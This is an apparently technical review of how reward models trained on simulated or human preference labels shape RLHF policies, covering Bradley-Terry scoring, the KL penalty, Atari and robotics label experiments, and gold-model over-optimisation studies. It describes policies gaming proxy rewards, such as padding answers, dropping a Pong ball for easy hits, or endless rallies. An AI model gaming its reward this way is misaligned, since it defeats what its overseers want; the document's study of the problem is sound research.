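# Reward models trained on simulated and on human preference labels: effects on the trained policy and on the KL penalty

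## How preference labels become a reward and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or any other system that acts, on judgements of which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method from early work on control problems to the release of ChatGPT, which made it famous.

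Preference labels originally came from people, who are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Researchers and companies therefore get many of their labels from a prompted language model, a large reward model, or sometimes a few lines of code. Whatever its source, a label records only that one response was preferred to another, and the same procedure turns it into a reward and then into behaviour. Any difference between labellers can affect the trained model only through that procedure.

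### From labels to scores

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The next step is to collect preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on several language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

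The label records only which answer was preferred, not why. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, more cautious and much longer, and which of these properties the reward model learns to reward depends on thousands of other labels.

A reward model has to turn such records into numbers. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. In Lambert's derivation each response has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e to the power r gives

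P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each label it minimises the loss

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2.2 higher, the loss drops to 0.11, and if it scores 2.2 lower, the loss rises to 2.31.

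Now suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses and 90 choose A. Ninety labels pull the gap between the scores wider and ten pull it back. With a gap of d, the average loss is −0.9 log sigmoid(d) − 0.1 log sigmoid(−d), and its slope is sigmoid(d) − 0.9. The slope reaches zero where sigmoid(d) equals 0.9, which means d = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The reward model has turned a frequency into a distance. The same sum for other frequencies gives:

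| Share of labels for A | Gap r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 53% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair, so the network combines information from similar pairs, and the gaps come to reflect how predictable the labels are. The last row matters for simulated labels. When all the labels on a kind of pair agree, a wider gap always lowers the loss, and only the limits of the network and its training stop the gap from growing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had this problem when they always marked the response with the higher true score as preferred. The resulting reward models were miscalibrated, and the researchers rescaled the scores afterwards against soft labels (probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a single choice). A perfectly consistent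 labeller will tend to produce wider gaps than a group whose members disagree, even where most of the group favours the same responses.

The implied preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2.2 and 0 imply a 90% preference for the higher-scoring response, and so do scores of 102.2 and 100. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change these preferences, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 3 on another. Practitioners choose the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Multiplying the scores, however, changes the implied preferences. Doubling every score widens the gap from 2.2 to 4.4 and raises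 the implied preference from 90% to nearly 99%.

### From scores to a policy

The third step trains the policy, which is the language model itself. It produces a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is not the whole reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the now standard form

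R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy, normally the SFT model from which training began. The log ratio measures how much more likely training has made this response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved.

The coefficient β sets the size of the KL penalty. If training makes a response four times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the log ratio is 1.39. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.14 points of reward, which is small compared with the 0.85 points that separate the responses in a pair with 70% agreement. At β = 1 the penalty is 1.39 points, which exceeds that gap. Raising β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy and makes it respond less to differences in score. Adding a constant to all the scores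 for a prompt raises every response equally, so the best policy stays the same. Changing the spread of the scores has the same effect as changing β, because the closed form of the best policy divides the scores by β.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. It also keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the scores are unreliable for other responses.

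Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model, with no further training of the policy. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This still shifts the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence that Gao and colleagues computed as log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and only 10 for n = 60,000. Because best-of-n needs no reinforcement learning, researchers often use it to test a reward model by itself.

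Either method can over-optimise, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of summarisation policies against one reward model at different values of β, then asking human labellers to compare the summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. All the labels in that experiment came from people, so over-optimisation is not specific to simulated labels. It results from optimising heavily against a reward model that imperfectly predicts a judge's preferences, whether the judge is human or simulated.

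More labels make the reward model a better copy of the labeller's preferences, though the returns are modest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the gain in true reward as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labels. If that is right, ten times as many labels justify at most about 2.3 nats more KL divergence. Their model simplifies by treating the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve, but the formula fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in those experiments.

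### Simulated labels and their two purposes

Simulated labels come in several kinds. Scripted labels come from a known reward function. In a simulated walking task, for example, code adds up the reward in each of two clips and labels the one with the larger total as preferred. Scripted labels are common in robotics and games but rare for open-ended text, which has no such function. Gold-model labels come from a large reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth during an experiment, as Gao et al. and Aouad et al. did. The gold model may be a poor judge of quality, but the experiment is still valid because it measures how smaller reward models depart from a standard that experimenters can query at will. AI labels come from a language model that compares two responses. They can be plain choices or soft labels based on the model's probabilities for "A" and "B".

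The purpose of the labels matters at least as much as their kind. Some researchers imitate human labellers to test training methods cheaply, so they want the labels to reproduce human error too. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses a scripted labeller with adjustable faults. It can choose partly at random, flip 10% of its answers, give extra weight to the end of a clip, declare ties, or skip a pair in which neither clip contains the desired behaviour. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for language-model training, flips a quarter of its AI labels for the same reason.

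Some methods use simulated preference labels to replace human labels, so there is no reason to add errors deliberately, for example by flipping a quarter of the labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model picks the response that better fits a written principle, and a reward model learns from its choices.

A labeller can therefore be good for training a model but bad for testing training methods, or the reverse. A perfectly consistent expert judge would provide good training data but a misleading test, because a method tuned on its labels might fail on the contradictory labels of a real crowd. A faithful imitation of a tired crowd would provide a good test but poor training data. When a paper claims that simulated labels "work", the claim could mean that they rank training methods in the same order as human labels would, or that they produce a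 better model, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### Noise and bias

Labellers make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Label noise is random error, which averages out over many labels. Labeller bias is a systematic departure from the desired judgement, so collecting more labels does not average it out.

If the longer summary is the better one in 80% of pairs, a script that always picks the longer summary is right 80% of the time. A careless reader who judges quality correctly but slips at random on one pair in five is equally accurate. Taking the majority of five labels per pair raises the reader's accuracy to 94% but leaves the script's at 80%, because the script gives the same label every time.

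The reward models differ more than the labels do. The careless reader's mistakes don't favour any particular property, so a reward model trained on enough of those labelled pairs learns quality. A reward model trained on the script's labels learns length, and it will predict further labels from the script almost perfectly. Length was a tolerable guide to quality among ordinary summaries, but a policy trained to score highly on this reward model soon produces padding, because it can write summaries of any length.

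*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare noisy and biased labels. Each response is a list of 20 features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A noisy annotator chooses between two responses based on the difference in their true rewards plus a random number. A biased teacher uses the true weights plus a fixed shift. More labels from the annotator bring the direction of the estimated weights closer to that of the true weights, whereas more labels from the teacher bring it closer to that of the shifted weights.

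Random label noise still shrinks the reward gap between responses. If 90% of careful labels would favour A and a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, the share for A becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the gap in the table shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. The responses keep their order, but at the same β the reward gives a much weaker incentive to change the policy. A comparison between a noisy labeller and a clean one at a fixed β is therefore partly a comparison of reward scales. Aouad and colleagues found the same square-root law with noisy labels as with clean ones. In their set-up, however, the chance of an error depends only on how close the two true rewards are, so the result doesn't cover a labeller that favours longer responses.

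Actual label noise is also less uniform than random flips applied at the same rate to every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that public preference datasets contain suspect labels regardless of the source of annotation, and argues that these labels cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic labels are low in noise and high in bias. This is plausible for a single prompted model, whose quirks recur in every label, but people can share a bias too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, each of whom is 15 percentage points more likely to favour an emotionally validating answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47,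 which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap more than triples the odds of the validating answer under the optimal policy. Hiring more people in the same conditions would measure the three-point shift more precisely but not remove it. Nobody has shown that this bias exists in a real dataset. Bias may also arise after the labelling. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on human labels, preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

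AI labellers are commonly checked by how often they agree with people, but that rate cannot separate noise from bias. People often disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that each pair has a majority answer and that each person gives it independently with the same probability. Agreement of about 73% then implies a probability of 84%, so a labeller that always gave the majority answer would agree with any one person on only 84% of pairs. A labeller that agrees with people 73% of the time misses the majority answer on 16% of pairs, as an individual does, but those misses could be random or could be the same mistake on every pair of a certain type. For example,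 Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, against 66% between people, but still failed to reproduce their variability.

A labeller that copies a bias people share will agree with them more often. To tell noise from bias, one has to label the same pairs again and check whether the errors fall on different pairs, or sort the disagreements by a property such as length and check whether they mostly favour the same side, such as the longer response.

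## Games and simulated robots: scripted labels against human labels

Video games and robot simulators have a true reward, such as the game's score or the distance a robot has walked. Researchers can use this reward to check each human label, to generate scripted labels for training the same policy, and to measure how well the trained policy performs.

### The same tasks with people and with a script

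Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran an early direct comparison of scripted and human labels on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The policy had no access to the true reward. During training, a labeller viewed pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them. A reward model was trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, where a clip's score was the sum of the scores at each time step. The policy trained on the reward model's output as labelling continued.

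Most of the human labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received brief instructions for each task and spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. The script chose whichever clip had earned more true reward. On the robotics tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. On the Atari games, they compared 5,500 human labels with scripted sets, including sets of 5,500 and 3,300.

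| Task | Human labels compared with scripted labels | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most robotics tasks | Equally efficient at best, half as efficient at worst | None for specific tasks |
| Ant (a walking robot) | Clearly better | Instructions to favour an upright robot |
| Most Atari games | Similar or slightly worse, often on a par with 40% fewer scripted labels | Labelling errors, inconsistent contractors, uneven pace of labelling |
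| Q*bert | Worse; the policy never beat the first level | Short clips that are hard to judge |
| Enduro (a driving game) | Better | Credit for any progress towards passing a car |

The uneven pace of human labeling matters because the policy changes while people label. If contractors work in bursts, many labels cover the policy's behavior during those bursts and few cover its behavior at other times. Scripted labels avoid this problem because they arrive immediately and on schedule.

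On Ant, the contractors were instructed to judge the robot first on whether it stood upright or, failing that, on how high it held its body, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The researchers call the effect of the contractors' criteria reward shaping, which means changing a reward so that it guides a learner towards the goal earlier. The human labels' advantage came from the instructions, so a script that followed the same instructions might have done just as well.

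In Enduro, a policy that acts at random seldom passes a car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, whereas people gave credit for coming close to passing one. The advantage of human labels depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used a different algorithm in a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and reached about 1,600 points with scripted labels alone, where the earlier algorithm had scored zero.

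Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Christiano and colleagues' results with human labels each come from a single training run, while those with scripted labels average three or five. One of the researchers supplied the human labels for two robotics tasks. The researchers also removed the penalty for large joint torques from the robotics rewards, because otherwise the scripted labels would have depended on torque, which the contractors could not see in a video.

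The researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to a fixed standard deviation, so a more consistent labeller could not influence the policy more strongly merely by producing a larger reward scale. In this respect, the comparison is better controlled than most comparisons on language models.

### Mistakes and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues examined further why human labels sometimes did worse than scripted ones. They tested nine Atari games, first training the policy on recordings of an expert player, and used up to 6,800 labels. Human labels beat scripted ones on Beamrider, did about as well on most games, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

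Human labels contradicted the game's score on 5% to 10% of pairs. The researchers added random errors at that rate to the scripted labels to measure their effect. Performance barely fell in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors therefore explain part of the failure there but little of the failure on Pong and Breakout.

The rest came from labellers who wanted something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Measured against the score, this is labeller bias, though wanting the character to stay alive is reasonable. Human labels also arrived less often, about every six hours, or twelve rounds of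 training, while scripted labels arrived after every round.

The loss function may have reduced the effect of the random mistakes. Both teams assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, so they replaced the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This keeps the loss on any one label from exceeding −log 0.05, or about 3.0, even when P for that label is near zero.

Error-free labels did not prevent over-optimisation. When Christiano and colleagues collected scripted labels only at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them. The predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When labelling continued during training, labellers could mark down such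 behaviour once it appeared. Language-model training often lacks this protection because the reward model usually learns from a fixed set of labels before policy training starts.

### Scripts that make specified errors

A script that always reads the reward correctly is a poor imitation of a person, so Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* around scripts with one fault each. Their general labeller prefers clip A to clip B with probability

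sigmoid(k[G(A) − G(B)]), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t.

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip of H steps. The constant k sets how reliably the labeller picks the better clip. When k is zero, the labeller chooses at random, and as k goes to infinity, it always picks the clip with the higher total. When γ is below 1, earlier steps count for less.

| Labeller | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
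| Stochastic | Picks at random with the probability above, at k = 1 |
| Mistake | Makes the Oracle's choice, then flips it with probability 0.1 |
| Myopic | Compares discounted totals, with γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Discards the pair if even the better clip falls below a threshold |
| Equal | Records a soft label of 0.5 if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

The stochastic labeller errs mostly on close pairs. It is wrong 48% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 0.1, and 10% of the time when they differ by 2.2. The mistake labeller flips obvious and hard choices equally often. The myopic labeller puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The skip and equal thresholds are each a tenth of the reward that the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length, so they change as the policy changes.

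Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Wrong labels, from the stochastic and mistake labellers, hurt results the most. Skipping and declaring ties did little harm, and on Quadruped, a hard four-legged walking task, they gave better results than the oracle's perfect labels. A likely reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model to separate their scores, while a soft label of 0.5 pulls the scores together.

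Their paper gives these results as charts, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reran most of the labellers and printed the numbers in *RIME*. The numbers below are for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two original algorithms. They are total reward for the walking tasks and percentage of successes for the arm tasks.

| Labeller | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
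| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| Mistake, 30% flipped | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

The result in the last row is worse than it looks, because that labeller gave at least twice as many labels as the researchers allowed at error rates below 20%. With 10% of labels flipped, PEBBLE still reached 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press. The differences among the first four rows are less certain, because results on Quadruped and Hammer varied widely between runs.

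Adding more labels offset much of the harm from randomly flipped labels, as expected. Cheng and colleagues proposed an algorithm that filters out suspect labels and reverses the least plausible ones. With 30% of labels wrong, doubling the number of labels raised the algorithm's score on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%.

### Whether scripted errors resemble human ones

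Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-written reward function on nearly 40% of pairs, but the algorithm still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels. If a random 40% of the labels had been wrong, each would have carried about 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 about three bits, which seems far too little to learn a backflip from. More likely, many of the disagreements were over pairs of similar quality, or reflected a different but workable idea of a backflip.

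Context is another source of disagreement. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high rates of disagreement between people and scripts. In one example, people could see that a robot in a maze was heading the right way, but the script's reward didn't reflect this. Some existing methods also did better with scripted than with human labels on easy walking tasks, so a test with scripts alone would have overstated how well they work with human labels.

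Scripted labels can also understate how well a method performs with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared its proposed method with two others that differed from each other only in the algorithm that trained the policy. One of these two did much worse with scripted labels than with human labels, while the other hardly changed, so the gap between them depended on the source of the labels. The proposed method performed best on average with both sources.

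The gap between scripted and human labels is smaller in more recent results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven robotics datasets. Almost all of the difference comes from two datasets for one walking robot, where scores were 7 and 17 points lower with human labels. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a new task.

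### From control tasks to language models

In these experiments the true reward both generates the scripted labels and grades the finished policy, which gives scripted labels an advantage over human ones. When human labels produced a bad Pong player, they had failed to convey the game's score, though the policy may have done much of what the labellers asked for. Open-ended text has no such score, so a language model trained on AI labels and graded by a similar AI judge could have the same advantage, and nobody could check it against a known reward. Using a gold model to generate the labels provides a measurable target again.

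The control experiments also provide little evidence about the KL coefficient, because Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards and started from randomly initialised networks, with no competent reference policy to stay close to. The difference between label noise and labeller bias should still carry over to language models. AlpacaFarm flips 25% of labels, as the mistake labeller does at a lower rate, and these flips imitate only noise.

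Researchers still use scripted labels to test new methods. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) wanted reward models to learn how strong a preference is as well as its direction. An ordinary label is the same whether one clip earned 11 points and the other 10, or 100 and 10. Their method ranks pairs by a measure of preference strength and trains the reward model to order its score gaps the same way. To test this on control tasks, they generated 5,000 labels per task from the true reward and used the difference in reward as the measure of strength. They then trained policies on three simulated robots and a motorway-merging task, five times each. The policies generally did better than those from ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

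A real labeller cannot report the difference in true reward, so the method needs a substitute, such as how quickly the person answered. In separate tests without a policy, the method with simulated response times matched ordinary training with only 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' judgements of text. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the workers' other duties, such as writing justifications, obscured the signal. Agreement among annotators worked better, adding 3 percentage points on a separate reward-model benchmark. The simulated times had the link between speed and preference strength that the method needed built in, so tests on them could not show that the link was missing from the human data.

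## Experiments in which a reward model plays the human

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score throughout as their measure of true quality.

### The gold model and its proxies

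A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of the labelled pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then applied best-of-n or PPO against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

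One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results on a single prompt vary like this, so the researchers averaged over many prompts.

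They also reused the same responses for every value of n. If N responses to a prompt are sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest, the response at rank i has the highest proxy score among n chosen at random with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. With four responses and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Multiplying each response's gold score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected gold score of best-of-n.

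### How much optimisation best-of-n applies

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation is applied. Keeping the first response that falls in the top 1%, for example, gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

The best-of-n formula given earlier follows from a response's rank. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that the proxy scores lower. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all fall below u. The KL divergence is the average log of this density over best-of-n responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so

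KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This derivation assumes that responses never tie. Suppose a policy writes only two responses, each half the time. For large n, best-of-n almost always returns the better one. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) therefore treat the formula as an upper bound.

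### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the average gold score, a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The paper calls these constants α and β, but its β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both constants depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

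In this illustration, a = 1, and b is 0.2 for a good proxy and 0.3 for a worse one.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score, b = 0.2 | Gold score, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). The peak comes at about 1,400 responses with the better proxy and about 43 with the worse one. With the worse proxy, the policy has lost most of its gain by 60,000 responses.

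The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small d. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence (d²) of about 20 nats.

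Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a comparable measure of optimization across the two methods. A policy can also move far from its starting point without affecting the reward at all, for instance by adopting a new greeting. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

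### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy lowers the gain but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with a proxy score of 2 then have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 average 2. The proxy score rises twice as much as the average gold score, but more optimisation still raises both.

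The observed fall therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In such responses, a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality. Because the labels match the gold score exactly, this systematic error arises in the reward model.

### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size and only *b* fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mostly delayed and softened the decline. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

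Above about 2,000 labels, adding more also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same labels helped less than adding new ones. Four passes through 2,000 labels left the validation loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for guessing, while one pass through 8,000 labels lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of label count, so Aouad and colleagues looked for one. They varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. Their formula uses the square root of a logarithm, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. When they drew labels at random according to the gap in gold scores, 33.6% of the labels changed and the fit worsened slightly, to an R² of about 95%. They didn't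 test the formula on human labels or by training a policy.

Fresh labels gathered during training may help more than a larger initial batch. Suppose that k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, with a new proxy each time and the same constants throughout. The reinforcement-learning curve then gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single run to d = 4 scores 1.78, while four rounds of d = 1 score 1 each, for a total of 4. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail for very short rounds. Its prediction is in the same direction as the Atari results, where labelling throughout training revealed behaviour that a frozen reward model kept rewarding.

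### The KL penalty as early stopping

A KL penalty could stop the policy before it moves too far, or steer it towards better responses at the same KL divergence. To test for the second effect, Gao and colleagues trained policies with different KL coefficients and plotted gold score against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A larger coefficient only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, as stopping the training early would have done.

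The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers therefore switched the penalty off in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

Later work complicates the finding by showing that the choice of reference policy can matter as well as the strength of the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a penalty that weakens on a schedule with one whose reference policy is periodically replaced by the current policy. The two have the same optimum at each stage in theory, but resetting the reference policy worked better than the schedule, which in turn worked better than a fixed coefficient.

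The KL penalty's protection also has a theoretical limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to more useful policies. Choosing the penalty's coefficient, β, is a separate problem that depends on the reward scale.

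### Flipped labels and ensembles

Gao and colleagues' gold model labels more consistently than a group of people would. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences.

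These experiments reproduced the general pattern, but over-optimisation under best-of-n was hard to see with clean labels because they were limited to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Flipping 25% of the labels made it visible, probably because a dataset with flipped labels acts like a smaller one. At that error rate, each label carries about 0.19 bits of information, so the 46,000 labels were worth roughly 8,700 clean ones.

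Their remedy was to train five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds and combine the scores. They tried three rules:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose five proxies score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give another response 1.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first response ahead, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.5 to 1. So does the variance rule, which gives the first response 0 and the second 1.5 if the multiplier is 0.5.

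The table compares ensembles with single proxies of 44 million parameters. The win rates count how often the gold model scored the variance rule's response higher.

| Measure | Clean labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in final gold score, best-of-n | up to about 30% | up to about 75% |
| Win rate, best-of-n | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| Win rate, PPO | 60.2% | 63.0% |

The win rate barely changed, so the 75% figure makes the improvement look larger than it was. Over-optimisation had probably left the single proxies with only a small gain, so even a modest improvement on it was large in percentage terms.

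Under best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules also needed a small KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy trained on flipped labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which prevented over-optimisation but lowered the gold score considerably. PPO without an ensemble could produce padded answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy gave the correct airport and then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub.

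PPO seems to have pushed the policy toward responses on which the proxies disagreed. With flipped labels, training on the mean raised the variance among the five proxies' scores about 2.5-fold, while training with the variance rule raised it by only about 20%.

An ensemble can detect only errors that differ between its members. Random flips can cause such errors, because proxies with different seeds may fit the flipped labels differently. A labeller that always favours long answers would mislead all five proxies in the same way, so their variance would stay low. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because all the members make similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues' success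 is therefore good evidence that ensembles help with label noise, but only weak evidence that they help with labeller bias.

### Reasoning judges

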